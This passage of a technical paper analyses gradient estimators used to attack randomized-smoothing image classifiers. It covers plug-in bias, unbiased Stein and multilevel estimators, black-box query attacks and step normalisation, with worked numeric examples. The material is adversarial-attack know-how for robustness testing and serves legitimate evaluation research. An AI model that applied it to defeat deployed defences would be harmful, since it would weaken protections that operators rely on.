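Multiply this by ∇Ĝ and take the average. The product of e with the sampling error in ∇Ĝ leaves a covariance, and the e² term leaves a variance. The bias of the plug-in gradient is then, to leading order,

Cov(p, ∇p) / (mG²) − Var(p) ∇G / (mG³)

where Cov(p, ∇p) is a vector with one covariance per pixel. The second term points along −∇G, the direction in which the attack should move anyway, so it only makes the step longer. The first term can turn the step. It arises because the same noise draws appear in the numerator and the denominator: a batch that happens to have low probabilities has both an unusual gradient and a small denominator that magnifies it.

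The two terms combine into a single expression, because the gradient of Var(p) is 2 Cov(p, ∇p):

bias ≈ (1/2m) ∇( Var(p) / G² )

So the average plug-in step follows the true gradient plus a small push towards images on which the right class's probability varies more relative to its mean. Mean loss has the same bias, but the plug-in reduces it by a factor that grows with m.

The ratio Var(p)/G² also shows when in an attack the bias is likely to be large. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most G(1 − G) and the ratio is at most (1 − G)/G. This bound is about 0.01 when the smoothed classifier is 99% sure of the right class, 1 when G has fallen to one half, and 9 when it has fallen to 0.1. The excess in the loss is roughly the ratio divided by 2m. With 64 samples and G at one half, the leading-order formula gives an excess of less than 0.01, small next to the true loss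 of 0.69. The bias is worst after the attack has driven G well below one half, when it may no longer matter.

This bound applies to the loss, but the gradient of the loss may still change quickly from one image to the next. The formula also assumes that Ĝ is rarely far from G, which is a poor assumption for small batches.

### The objective that the plug-in gradient follows

The plug-in estimator is biased for −∇log G, but it is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of something else. The loss of one batch is an ordinary differentiable function of the image and the m noise draws. The exchange argument applies to it directly, so the average plug-in gradient is the exact gradient of

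L_m(x′) = E[ −log( (1/m) Σ F(x′ + δ_i)_y ) ]

Let L_m be the expected loss of the mean probability over m noisy copies. At m = 1 this is the mean loss, and as m grows it falls towards the intended objective, −log G(x′)_y, without ever rising. To see why it never rises, note that the mean of m + 1 probabilities equals the average of the m + 1 means obtained by leaving out one probability at a time. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of that average is at most the average of the losses, and taking expectations gives L_{m+1} ≤ L_m.

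The number of noise samples, m, therefore affects which images have the highest loss, as well as how noisy the attack's steps are. In the earlier example, perturbation A (a probability of 0.45 on every draw) fools the smoothed classifier, and perturbation B (0.001 on 30% of draws, 0.9 on the rest) does not. A has a loss of 0.80 for every m, while B has 2.15 at m = 1, 1.01 at m = 2 and 0.67 at m = 3. An attack that maximised L_1 or L_2 perfectly would therefore select B, and one that maximised L_3 would select A. Three samples are enough here because the chance that every draw in a batch is bad falls quickly as m grows. A network that gave its worst probabilities on a larger share of draws would need more.

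This objective also appears in latent-variable models, which explain an observation through a hidden random variable. The log-likelihood of such a model is the logarithm of an average over that variable. Burda and colleagues' importance-weighted autoencoder replaces the average with a sample mean of K terms. Mnih and Rezende (2016), in *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives*, describe the result as a tighter lower bound on the log-likelihood than earlier methods gave. For a smoothed classifier, the noise δ is the hidden variable, the right class's probability is the likelihood and m corresponds to K. Mnih and Rezende also developed an unbiased gradient estimator for such objectives, but it is unbiased for the gradient of the K-sample bound, which differs from the gradient of the true log-likelihood.

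Training raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so the true value must be at least as high as the bound. An untargeted attack instead lowers a lower bound on log G, which it can do just by widening the gap between the two, without reducing log G itself, as with mean loss. A targeted attack raises the bound, so it has the same guarantee as training.

Luo, Beatson and colleagues (2020) show in *SUMO* that minimising a biased estimate can increase the bias instead of improving the fit. They fitted a latent-variable model to a two-dimensional funnel-shaped distribution, using an objective that required them to minimise a log-likelihood. The true objective, a measure of the difference between two distributions, can never be negative, but when they used the importance-weighted bound with small K, the estimates fell towards minus infinity. A sufficiently large K helped but required much more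 computation.

An attack on a smoothed classifier should be less affected by this error. Luo and colleagues put no limit on how far a neural network's weights could move, whereas an attack can move the image only within a ball of radius ε around the original. The network is fixed and has a maximum slope, so the gap is bounded, but the error is still in the same direction.

### Two noise draws worked through

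For an exact comparison, suppose an image has two pixels and the noise takes two values, each with probability one half. For the first value, p = 0.9 and ∇p = (−0.6, 0). For the second, p = 0.1 and ∇p = (0, −0.2). Then G = 0.5 and ∇G = (−0.3, −0.1), so the true gradient of −log G is (0.6, 0.2), and the attack should mainly change the first pixel.

With m = 1, the plug-in estimate −∇p/p is (0.67, 0) on the first draw and (0, 2) on the second, averaging (0.33, 1.0). The second pixel's component is now three times the first's, because dividing by 0.1 magnifies a small gradient tenfold.

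With m = 2, half of the batches contain one draw of each kind and give the right answer, (0.6, 0.2). A quarter contain the first draw twice and give (0.67, 0), and a quarter contain the second draw twice and give (0, 2). The average is (0.47, 0.60), which still favours the wrong pixel. Batches with two low-probability draws contribute 0.50 of the 0.60 in the second coordinate.

Substituting Var(p) = 0.16 and Cov(p, ∇p) = (−0.12, 0.04) into the leading-order formula gives a bias of (−0.096, 0.288)/m. The table compares this with the exact bias.

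| Samples m | Average estimate | Exact bias | Leading-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.33, 1.00) | (−0.27, 0.80) | (−0.10, 0.29) |
| 2 | (0.47, 0.60) | (−0.13, 0.40) | (−0.05, 0.14) |
| 4 | (0.55, 0.34) | (−0.05, 0.14) | (−0.02, 0.07) |
| 8 | (0.58, 0.25) | (−0.02, 0.05) | (−0.01, 0.04) |
| 16 | (0.59, 0.22) | (−0.01, 0.02) | (−0.01, 0.02) |

At m = 2 the formula gives the correct signs for the bias but only 36% of its size, because it assumes that Ĝ is close to 0.5, and Ĝ is 0.1 in a quarter of the batches. By m = 16 it accounts for nearly 90% of the bias. A tester who uses the formula to decide whether a batch of two or four is large enough will underestimate the bias.

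How much the bias matters also depends on the scatter of the estimates. At m = 16, the second coordinate of a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.11, more than five times its bias of 0.02. If the gradient stayed the same from step to step and the attack drew fresh noise each time, the accumulated bias would equal the accumulated scatter after about 28 steps. Scatter would therefore be the bigger problem in an attack of a few steps, and bias in an attack of hundreds. These figures are only a rough guide, because in a real attack the gradient changes as the attack alters the image.

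### Removing the bias

The simplest remedy is to drop the logarithm, which does not change the best image. The average of −∇p_i is an unbiased estimate of −∇G. In the example, its expected value is (0.3, 0.1) for every m, exactly half the true gradient of −log G. On any batch, the estimates with and without the logarithm differ only by the positive factor 1/Ĝ, which disappears if the attack rescales every step to unit length.

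One can also keep the logarithm and estimate the numerator and denominator from independent batches of noise. The covariance is then zero, and the average estimate is −∇G multiplied by the average of 1/Ĝ, so it has the right direction. With one sample in each batch, the example gives an average of (1.67, 0.56), which is 2.8 times too long. The second batch needs no backpropagation, but it adds variance and has no advantage over dropping the logarithm.

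The jackknife, an older statistical method, estimates bias by leaving out one sample at a time. To correct the loss, it multiplies the loss of the full batch by m and subtracts m − 1 times the average loss of the m batches that each omit one sample. This cancels the bias proportional to 1/m and leaves a remainder of order 1/m². The smaller batches reuse probabilities the network has already computed, so the tester needs no extra passes and can backpropagate through the corrected loss once.

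In the two-draw example, the jackknife is exact at m = 2 only because a mixed batch happens to have exactly the true mean. At m = 4 it averages (0.64, 0.09), an overcorrection nearly as large as the original error. Luo and colleagues trained models of handwritten characters with a jackknife version of the importance-weighted bound and with the ordinary bound. With 50 samples, the jackknife version did slightly worse on both datasets.

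Removing the bias completely requires a random number of samples. The intended loss equals L_1 plus an infinite series of corrections, L_2 − L_1, L_3 − L_2 and so on. A Russian-roulette estimator stops the series at a random point and divides each correction it computes by the probability of reaching it. This gives more weight to the corrections it often skips, so its average is exactly the intended loss. *SUMO* applies this idea to the log-likelihood.

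Removing the bias increases the variance. Luo and colleagues show that the stopping rule with the best theoretical balance, which reaches the k-th term with probability 1/k, has an infinite expected number of terms and no finite bound on its variance. In practice they used this rule for the first 80 terms and a faster cut-off after that, which reduced the expected number of terms to about five. They could not prove that the variance was finite, but training converged. In some experiments they also clipped very large gradients, which reintroduces a little bias.

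### Multilevel estimates and what they cost

Goda and Ishikawa (2019), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of log marginal likelihood*, avoid the infinite computation by doubling the batch size from one level to the next. Level 0 is the plug-in loss of N₀ samples. Each later level ℓ uses N₀·2^ℓ samples to compute a correction, which is the loss of the whole batch minus the average of its two halves' losses. The expected corrections add up to the difference between the small-batch loss and the intended one. In the two-draw example with N₀ = 1, the second coordinate of the gradient starts at 1.00, and corrections of −0.40, −0.26, −0.09, −0.03 and so on bring the total towards the true value of 0.20.

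At each step the estimator picks one level at random, computes the gradient of its correction and divides by the probability of picking that level. Splitting the batch into halves is what keeps the variance under control. The mean of the whole batch is the average of the two half-batch means, so first-order sampling errors cancel and only second-order ones remain. The variance of the correction then falls by a factor of four per level while its cost doubles. If the probability of picking level ℓ is proportional to 2^(−3ℓ/2), both the total variance and the expected cost are finite. (In the gradient formula that Goda and Ishikawa print, the first half's gradient has the second half's mean as its denominator, evidently a misprint.)

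A smoothed classifier meets their conditions. The fourth moment of p/G must be finite, which it is because p never exceeds 1, and ∇log p must be bounded, which it is because the network's slope has a maximum. With N₀ = 8, each step uses about 18 noisy copies on average. About 65% of steps use the basic batch of 8, and roughly one in 180 uses 256 or more.

Those rare steps can be too large in practice. At the level with 256 samples, the estimator divides the correction by a probability of 0.0036, which multiplies it by about 280. In a short attack, one such step could move the image to the far side of the ball. The tester could choose large batches more often, but this would take more computation on average. *Leveraging Nested MLMC for Sequential Neural Posterior Estimation with Intractable Likelihoods* (2024), which uses the same randomised scheme to fit simulation models, finds that making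 large batches rarer lowers the expected computation but raises the variance. Clipping the step or rescaling it to unit length would limit how far the image moves, but would make the step biased.

No published attack on a smoothed classifier appears to use the jackknife, Russian roulette or multilevel sampling. The two explicit constructions for the logarithm of a mean appeared a few months after Kaur and colleagues wrote that they knew of no unbiased estimator. Plain SmoothAdv also has little need for these methods, since dropping the logarithm gives an unbiased gradient without extra computation.

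They would be more useful for an objective that adds several logarithms. Feng and colleagues train against an attack that maximises −log G for the right class plus a multiple of log G for the strongest wrong class. The tester cannot drop the logarithms here, because that would change the relative sizes of the two gradients, which matter for this objective. Both terms have the ratio bias, and choosing the strongest wrong class from the sample mean adds the switching bias described above.

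An unbiased gradient does not guarantee a strong attack, which suggests that a tester should not choose a loss for its unbiasedness alone. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* compared four losses against a defence that averages probabilities over random image transformations. Mean loss, whose gradient is unbiased, gave the weakest attack. Cross-entropy of the mean probability did better, although its gradient is biased. The strongest attacks used averaged logits, and they did about equally well with the margin and with cross-entropy, whose gradient is biased there too. The paper attributes the ranking to the variance of the gradients, but changing the loss also changed the objective, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the ranking.

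### Losses and estimators compared

In the table, p̄ and z̄ are averages over the m noisy copies, and "bias" means bias relative to the gradient of the loss in the first column.

| Loss | Gradient estimator | Bias | Order in m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability, −G | −∇p̄ | None | Zero for every m |
| Mean logit of a target class t | ∇z̄_t | None | Zero for every m |
| Margin against a fixed class c | ∇z̄_c − ∇z̄_y | None | Zero for every m |
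| Mean loss | Average of −∇p_i/p_i | None | Zero for every m |
| Margin against the largest wrong class | The same, with c chosen from the sample mean | From batches that pick another class | Exponentially small with a clear leader; slow to shrink near a tie |
| Loss of the mean probability, −log G | Plug-in, −∇p̄/p̄ | Cov(p, ∇p)/(mG²) − Var(p)∇G/(mG³), to leading order | 1/m |
| m-sample objective, L_m | Plug-in, −∇p̄/p̄ | None | Zero for every m |
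| −log G | Jackknifed plug-in | Higher-order remainder | 1/m² |
| −log G | Russian roulette or randomised multilevel | None | Zero, with a random batch size and occasional very large steps |
| Hard-vote probability | Backpropagation through the vote | The entire gradient is missing | Does not shrink |

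## Estimating the gradient from outputs alone

Backpropagation returns a gradient of zero for a hard vote, even where the smoothed vote share changes with the input. An attacker can instead estimate the gradient of the smoothed classifier using only the network's outputs and the noise added to its inputs. This estimate is unbiased for both votes and probabilities, but it is so noisy on images that Salman and colleagues got a much weaker attack from it than from the biased plug-in estimator.

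### Differentiating the noise instead of the network

Let h be the output that the attacker wants to change. It can be a vote (1 if the network picks the right class, 0 otherwise) or the probability of the right class. Write H(x) for its average over the noise and t = x + δ for the noisy image. Then

H(x) = ∫ h(t) · (2πσ²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖t − x‖²/2σ²) dt

The image x now appears only in the Gaussian density, which is smooth whatever h looks like. Differentiating the density with respect to x multiplies it by (t − x)/σ², which is δ/σ², so

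∇H(x) = E[ (δ/σ²) · h(x + δ) ]

This is Stein's lemma. The course notes *Lecture 14* (2019) prove it this way for any measurable h, a condition loose enough to include every classifier in use. The Stein estimator replaces the expectation with an average over m noise draws:

ĝ = (1/m) Σ (δ_i/σ²) · h(x + δ_i)

Each term's expected value is ∇H(x), so the estimator is unbiased for every m. In the earlier one-pixel example, with x = 0 and σ = 0.5, the wrong class gets a vote whenever δ is positive. Averaging δ/σ² over all draws, with draws that give the wrong class no vote counted as zero, gives 0.399/0.5 ≈ 0.80, the slope that backpropagation missed.

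The formula works because moving the image in some direction makes noisy copies on that side more likely and copies on the other side less likely. If the network classifies copies on the two sides differently, the average changes. Salman and colleagues note that the attacker needs no backward pass, stores no intermediate results, and can target the smoothed hard classifier g directly instead of going through G. As with backpropagation, the estimate is unbiased only if the attack drops the logarithm.

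### How noisy the estimate is

A single term of the sum has squared length ‖δ‖²h²/σ⁴. With thousands of pixels, ‖δ‖² barely varies (its standard deviation is 2.6% of its mean when d = 3,072), so it can be replaced by its mean, dσ². The total variance of the estimate, summed over all pixels, is then

d · E[h²] / (σ²m)

less the squared length of the true gradient divided by m, which is negligible here. For a hard vote h² = h, so E[h²] is just the vote share p. Take a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.8 and σ = 0.5. The total variance is 3,072 × 0.8/0.25 = 9,830 for one sample and 9,830/m for m samples.

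Whether that is a lot depends on the length of the true gradient, which cannot exceed a known limit. The slope of H along a unit vector u is E[(u·δ)h]/σ². If h must lie between 0 and 1 and average p, this is largest when h is 1 on the draws furthest along u and 0 on the others. The base classifier then has a flat boundary, as in the worst case for the certified radius, and the slope is

φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ

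where φ is the standard normal density. Salman and colleagues derived this bound for their own proof of the certified radius. For p = 0.8 and σ = 0.5 it is 0.28/0.5, or about 0.56.

The squared length of the true gradient is at most 0.31 here. If it is 0.31, the estimate's total variance matches it at m = 9,830/0.31, or about 31,000 samples, and the estimate then typically lies 45° from the true gradient. With fewer samples, the cosine of the angle is roughly √(m/(m + 31,000)), so 128 samples give a cosine of 0.064, or an angle of 86°.

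The noise level σ cancels out of this comparison. The number of samples needed is p/φ(Φ⁻¹(p))² times the number of pixel values d, or about 10.2d at p = 0.8. A 224 × 224 colour photograph therefore needs about 1.5 million samples. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet, one attack step would take nearly half an hour. These figures are best cases because they assume the smoothed gradient has its maximum length. A gradient half that long needs four times as many samples.

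The dependence on dimension also arises without Gaussian noise. *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing* (2025) analyses a similar estimator that draws its directions from a sphere. Its bound on the average squared length also grows in proportion to d and falls as 1/B with B samples.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, give much larger sample counts for estimating the whole gradient, at 10 billion for CIFAR-10 and close to a trillion for ImageNet. They wanted to use the gradient in a proof, which requires a tight error bound that holds with high confidence, whereas an attacker needs only a roughly correct direction.

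### Baselines and antithetic pairs

Most of the noise in the plain estimator comes from a part of the output that carries no information. If the network gives the same answer on every copy, the true gradient is zero, but the estimator still returns that answer times the average noise vector. Because δ has mean zero, the attacker can subtract any constant b from every output without introducing bias:

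ĝ = (1/m) Σ (δ_i/σ²) · ( h(x + δ_i) − b )

The constant is called a baseline. The best choice is very nearly the mean output, which reduces E[h²] to the variance of h. For a hard vote the variance is p(1 − p), or 0.16 instead of 0.8, and the matching point falls from 31,000 samples to about 6,300. If the attacker takes the mean from the same batch, the expected estimate is multiplied by (m − 1)/m but keeps its direction. Mohapatra and colleagues use a fixed baseline of one half, which needs no estimate of p and does nearly as well when the vote is close.

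Antithetic sampling draws noise in pairs, δ and −δ, and uses the difference between the two outputs:

(δ/2σ²) · ( h(x + δ) − h(x − δ) )

Any constant cancels exactly, as does anything else that is the same on both sides, such as a tendency to err when the noise is unusually strong. However, each pair tests only one direction. Pairing therefore needs fewer network runs than the mean baseline when the two votes agree more often than independent votes would, and more when they agree less often. With a flat boundary, which is the unfavourable case, the two votes differ on 40% of pairs at p = 0.8, and pairing needs about 25% more network runs than the mean baseline.

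The table gives the number of network runs at which noise power equals signal power, for a hard vote with p = 0.8 and the steepest possible gradient.

| Method | Multiple of d | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 10.2 | 31,000 | 1,540,000 |
| Baseline of one half | 3.2 | 9,800 | 480,000 |
| Antithetic pairs | 2.6 | 7,800 | 384,000 |
| Mean vote as baseline | 2.0 | 6,300 | 307,000 |

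With any constant baseline, the estimate needs at least about d samples before its signal power matches its noise power. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) shows that the variance of any output under the noise is at least σ² times the squared length of the smoothed gradient. Putting this into the variance formula gives a noise power of at least d/m times the signal power. Zhang and Frank avoid estimating the gradient vector, which they say "would require prohibitively many samples", and build their certificate from the gradient's length alone.

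### The same formula in black-box attacks

Attackers who can query a model but cannot see its weights have long used a version of this estimator. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, give the common form. The attacker queries the model at x and at x + μu, where u is a standard normal draw and μ a small step, and computes

( J(x + μu) − J(x) ) / μ · u

for an attack loss J. Setting δ = μu turns this into (δ/μ²)(J(x + δ) − J(x)), which is the Stein estimator with noise level μ and the output at the unperturbed image as its baseline. It is therefore unbiased for the gradient of J smoothed with noise of size μ. Against an ordinary network this smoothing is a source of bias, and the attacker keeps μ small to limit it. Against a smoothed classifier the attacker can query the base network with μ = σ, and the smoothing is then exactly what the defender applies.

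Evolution strategies create random variants of the current candidate, score each one and move the candidate towards the variants that scored well. If the variants are Gaussian and the moves are weighted by score, the average move is proportional to the Stein estimate.

An older approach changes one pixel value at a time. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) compares the number of queries each approach needs in an attack on text recognition. Changing each of an image's d values up and down takes 2d queries per step, whereas probing q random directions takes 2q, whatever the size of the image. For a fixed q, however, the estimate becomes less accurate as d grows, because it combines only q random directions, which capture on average q/d of the gradient's squared length. With 64 pairs of queries on a CIFAR-10 image, that is 2%, which leaves the estimate at about 82° from the gradient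 even if every measured slope is exact.

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) encountered this limit when training networks. They smoothed the training loss over the network's weights, estimated its gradient from antithetic pairs, and noted that 256 outputs cover only 128 of the weight space's far more numerous dimensions.

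### Why the unbiased attack was weaker

Salman and colleagues compared the two estimators in an appendix by running attacks with each at several batch sizes. They found the unbiased attack "quite weak" and suspected its variance was too high, but left the question to future work.

The variance formula makes their suspicion very plausible. Their evaluations used at most 128 noise samples per step. They averaged probabilities instead of votes, which changes little. When the mean probability is 0.8, E[F²] lies between 0.64 and 0.8, so it takes between 25,000 and 31,000 samples for the noise power to fall to the signal power. At 128 samples, the noise power is at least about 200 times the signal power. The estimator they print also has no baseline, which would have removed most of this noise with negligible extra computation.

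The flat boundary again shows how this affects an attack, here with p = 0.8, σ = 0.5 and a perturbation budget of 0.5. Following the exact gradient to the edge of the ball lowers the vote share from 0.80 to 0.44, so the classifier misclassifies the image. An attack that instead takes 20 steps of length 0.05, with 128 fresh noise samples at each step and no baseline, follows a path of length 1.0. With a cosine of 0.064, however, it moves the image only 0.064 in the useful direction, and the vote share falls to 0.76. With the mean vote as a baseline, it falls to 0.71. Both attacks fail, even though there is an adversarial image well inside the ball and a flat boundary is the easiest kind to find.

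Salman and colleagues describe using the same noise draws at every step of their attack. If they also did so in this comparison, the errors in the gradient estimates would repeat instead of cancelling. At p = 0.8, about 80% of the noise power in the plain estimator comes from the mean output multiplied by the average noise vector. With reused draws, this term would push the image in nearly the same arbitrary direction at every step.

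Backpropagation has no such built-in dependence on the number of pixels. In the earlier model with a closed-form average, F(x) = Φ(a·x + b), the gradient at every noisy copy points along a, so a single backward pass gives the exact direction. With the values used there (a smoothed probability of 0.814, σ = 0.5 and ‖a‖ = 4) and 3,072 pixel values, the Stein estimator needs about 40,000 network runs to come within 45°, or 4,500 with the mean as a baseline. This example favours backpropagation, because a real network's gradients differ in direction from copy to copy, by an amount that depends on the network. But the Stein estimator is noisy even when the gradients all point the same way.

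Balauca and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. Their alternative to antithetic pairs averages backpropagated gradients at two perturbed copies of the weights. They acknowledge that this average does not generally recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps. On handwritten digits, with the tightest output bounds they compared, it still reached a certified accuracy of 91.9%, against 91.5% for the output-only method with 256 samples. It was also up to 40 times faster.

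Variance is enough to explain the weak attack, although the calculation does not prove that it was the only cause. If it was, the unbiased attack should match the biased one when the comparison is repeated with a baseline and tens of thousands of samples. The biased estimator did better because its error at m = 128 was small, while the unbiased one removed that error but added enough random variation to obscure the gradient.

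### Gradient estimation against randomised models

Finite differences have an additional problem when the model's answers are random. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, analyse a defence that answers each query with the true loss with probability q and with a decoy loss otherwise. On average, the attacker's estimate is

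q · ∇(true loss) + (1 − q) · ∇(decoy loss)

with both losses smoothed at level μ. More queries do not remove the second term, so the estimate stays biased. The randomness also adds variance, because the two queries in a difference may get answers from different losses. If the losses differ by at most κ, this contributes up to 2q(1 − q)κ²d/μ² to the average squared length of the estimate. Halving the step μ quadruples this term.

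The rest of their bound grows as d², which is pessimistic because it is derived by assuming that the loss changes at its maximum rate in whatever direction the attacker probes. For a loss that is close to linear, the squared length grows only as d.

The factor 1/μ² also amplifies sampling error when an attacker treats a smoothed classifier as a black box and takes differences of its reported vote shares. Suppose each reported share comes from 1,000 noisy copies, with p = 0.8, and the attacker uses μ = 0.01 on a CIFAR-10 image. Sampling error alone then contributes a noise power of about 9,830 for each direction probed. That is as noisy as a single term of the plain Stein estimator, but it takes 2,000 network runs instead of one. A tester with access to the base network should use the defender's own noise as the probe instead of taking small differences.

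Experiments on randomised defences fit this account. Javeri and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to each input, which lowered its accuracy by 1%. They allowed each attack 1,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The noise reduced the success rate of Bandit, which estimates gradients, from 98% to 41%. It reduced the success rate of Square, a random search that keeps any change that lowers the loss, only from 99% to 81%. Testing with Bandit alone would have overstated the network's robustness by at least 39 points.

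Dashtbani and colleagues propose random logit scaling, a defence that multiplies all the logits by a random factor before the model reports its probabilities. This corrupts the scores but never changes the top class, and they say it does not stop attacks that use only the predicted label. The Stein estimator for hard votes uses only the predicted label, so the scaling would not affect it.

Attackers usually respond to a random defence by averaging several answers. Javeri and colleagues ran the Square attack against an ImageNet network, averaging ten answers per query. It succeeded on 36% of images defended by random scaling and on 24% of those defended by their own method, which changes the scores deterministically to misdirect the attacker. They attribute the difference to the fact that averaging reduces variance but cannot remove a fixed bias, though they add that their evidence does not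 establish the cause. An attack that reversed direction whenever it stalled succeeded more often against their method, on 30% of images.

In their measurements on ten CIFAR-10 images, the deterministic defence rotated the exposed gradient by 25° to 28° on average. A step that is 28° off still moves 88% of its length in the right direction, while a step along a plain Stein estimate from 128 samples moves only 6%. A moderate bias can therefore harm a single step much less than the variance of an unbiased estimator, although the bias remains when the attacker takes more samples.

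### Checking one direction at a time

The Stein estimator is noisy because errors accumulate over thousands of pixels, but some useful quantities, such as the gradient's length, do not require an accurate value at every pixel. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate the length from the inner product of two independent gradient estimates. The errors in the two are unrelated, so they largely cancel, and the number of samples needed grows with √d instead of d. In the CIFAR-10 example with the mean vote as a baseline, about 110 votes for each estimate reduce the scatter of the product to the size of the squared length, while the same accuracy for the direction takes 6,300 votes.

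A tester can also measure the slope of the hard vote along a single chosen direction v by averaging (v·δ/σ²)(h − b). The scatter then comes from only one dimension. With 1,000 votes, the standard error in the example is about 0.03, compared with a maximum slope of 0.56. The tester can choose v by backpropagating through the soft probabilities, then use the hard votes to check whether moving along v reduces the vote for the right class. This check is most useful when G and g disagree, because the gradient of G may then point in a direction that barely changes the vote.

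## From gradient estimate to attack step: normalising, signs and momentum

Attacks usually modify the gradient estimate before using it to move an image. Most versions of PGD either keep only its direction and move a fixed distance, or keep only the sign of each entry. Both operations remove the bias that the logarithm introduces into SmoothAdv, because the logarithm changes the length of each estimate but not its direction. However, they also add their own bias, even when the original gradient estimate is unbiased.

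### One direction, with or without the logarithm

On any one batch of noisy copies, the SmoothAdv estimate −∇Ĝ/Ĝ is a positive multiple of the estimate without the logarithm, −∇Ĝ, so dividing each by its own length gives the same result:

(−∇Ĝ/Ĝ) / ‖∇Ĝ/Ĝ‖ = −∇Ĝ / ‖∇Ĝ‖

The signs agree too, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. Two attacks that start from the same image and use the same noise therefore take the same steps and produce the same adversarial image, even though one uses a biased gradient estimate and the other an unbiased one.

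The earlier two-draw example shows how normalising affects the bias. On the first draw, the right class has probability 0.9 and gradient (−0.6, 0), and on the second it has probability 0.1 and gradient (0, −0.2). A batch that contains only the second draw gives a step of (0, 2) with the logarithm and (0, 0.2) without it. After normalising, both steps are (0, 1), so the logarithm no longer gives such batches extra influence.

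With one noisy copy per step, normalised attacks on the mean loss, the mean probability and the loss of the mean probability are the same attack. With larger batches, the mean-loss attack takes different steps from the other two.

### Whether SmoothAdv normalises its steps

Standard PGD normalises the gradient. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* writes the update with a function that returns the unit-length direction of steepest ascent for the chosen norm. For ℓ2 this is the gradient divided by its length, and for ℓ∞ it is the sign of each entry. The ℓ2 version of PGD in Torchattacks, an open-source attack library, also divides the gradient by its length.

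Salman and colleagues give their PGD attack a constant step size of 2ε/T, for a budget ε and T steps. They do not mention normalising the gradient, but the step size strongly suggests that they did. With unit-length directions, T steps cover a distance of 2ε, enough to reach the edge of the ball and then move along it. With raw gradients, the attack would barely move a confidently classified image. If G = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the bound on the smoothed classifier's slope limits the gradient of −log G to a length of 0.054. For a budget of 0.5, the whole run would move the image little more than a tenth of the way to the edge.

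Other attacks reuse this design. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) adapted Salman and colleagues' public code, with 16 noise samples, 100 steps and the same rule for the step size. For one figure, it used a step size of 5 because the images looked slightly better. Torchattacks includes an ℓ∞ adaptation of the code that averages the probabilities over five noisy copies by default, takes the logarithm and uses the sign of the gradient. The logarithm doesn't affect the steps unless the average probability falls below 10⁻²⁰, where the code clamps it and the gradient becomes zero.

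This probably explains why Salman and colleagues got their best results from an estimator they knew was biased. If their steps had unit length, the bias could not have affected the attack.

### Where the logarithm still matters

The cancellation fails whenever the length of one batch's estimate affects the final step. The simplest case is an attack that moves along the raw gradient, as Uesato and colleagues' basic version does. A batch with a low Ĝ then moves the image further than a batch with a high one, and over many steps the image follows the biased average.

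The length also affects any attack that sums unnormalised gradients over several steps, as momentum does, even if the attack normalises the sum afterwards. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam have the same problem. Adam divides a running average of each pixel's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A constant factor on every gradient would cancel in this ratio, but 1/Ĝ differs from step to step, so it changes how much each step contributes to both averages.

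Adam also distorts the direction. In the two-draw example with one sample per step, its long-run average step is proportional to (1, 1), with or without the logarithm, although the first pixel's true gradient is three times the second's. Adam divides by each pixel's typical gradient size, which here removes most of the information about which pixel matters more.

Normalising cannot remove the bias from losses that combine several classes, such as Feng and colleagues' objective. For the right class y, a wrong class c and a weight λ, its estimated gradient is

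−∇Ĝ_y/Ĝ_y + λ ∇Ĝ_c/Ĝ_c

There are two denominators, which fluctuate separately from batch to batch, so the direction of the sum fluctuates with them and its bias survives.

Cross-entropy applied to averaged logits behaves better than it might seem to. Let q_c be the softmax probability of class c computed from the averaged logits z̄. The gradient is then

Σ q_c (∇z̄_c − ∇z̄_y), summed over the wrong classes c

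which is a weighted mixture of margin gradients. With only two classes there is a single term, so the normalised step is identical to the one for the mean-logit margin. With ten classes the two steps nearly coincide whenever one wrong class has most of the probability that does not belong to the right class.

### The bias that normalising adds

Dividing each estimate by its own length gives short estimates too much influence. In the two-draw example, the true ascent direction is (0.3, 0.1), or (0.95, 0.32) at unit length. With one sample per step, the normalised step is (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. The average step is (0.5, 0.5), which points 27° away from the true direction, even though the estimate of the mean probability's gradient was unbiased before the division.

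The table gives the angle between the average step and the true direction in this example.

| Samples m | −∇Ĝ, raw | −∇Ĝ/Ĝ, raw | Either, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 53° | 27° |
| 2 | 0° | 34° | 11° |
| 4 | 0° | 13° | 6° |
| 8 | 0° | 5° | 3° |

Normalising improves the biased estimate and worsens the unbiased one, so the two end up equally good. The normalised step beats the raw plug-in step in this example, but this does not hold in general.

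A second-order expansion shows what the error depends on. Let g be the true gradient, u its unit direction and C the covariance matrix of the gradient at a single noisy copy. When the sampling noise is small next to g, the average normalised step is turned away from u by approximately

−(Cu)⊥ / (m‖g‖²)

where ⊥ means the part at right angles to u. The turn shrinks as 1/m, like the plug-in bias, and it disappears if the noise has the same variance in every direction, because Cu then points along u. In the example the formula gives 27.5°/m, close to the exact values even for small m.

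For photographs, the bias from normalising may be much smaller than in a two-pixel example. If the sampling noise is spread over thousands of pixels, every batch's gradient has nearly the same length, so dividing by that length barely changes the average direction. The bias is larger when a few noisy copies have much larger gradients than the rest, for instance because they lie close to the base classifier's boundary. A tester can check for this by recording the gradient's length over a few dozen batches of the same image. If the lengths vary by only a few per cent, the bias is negligible.

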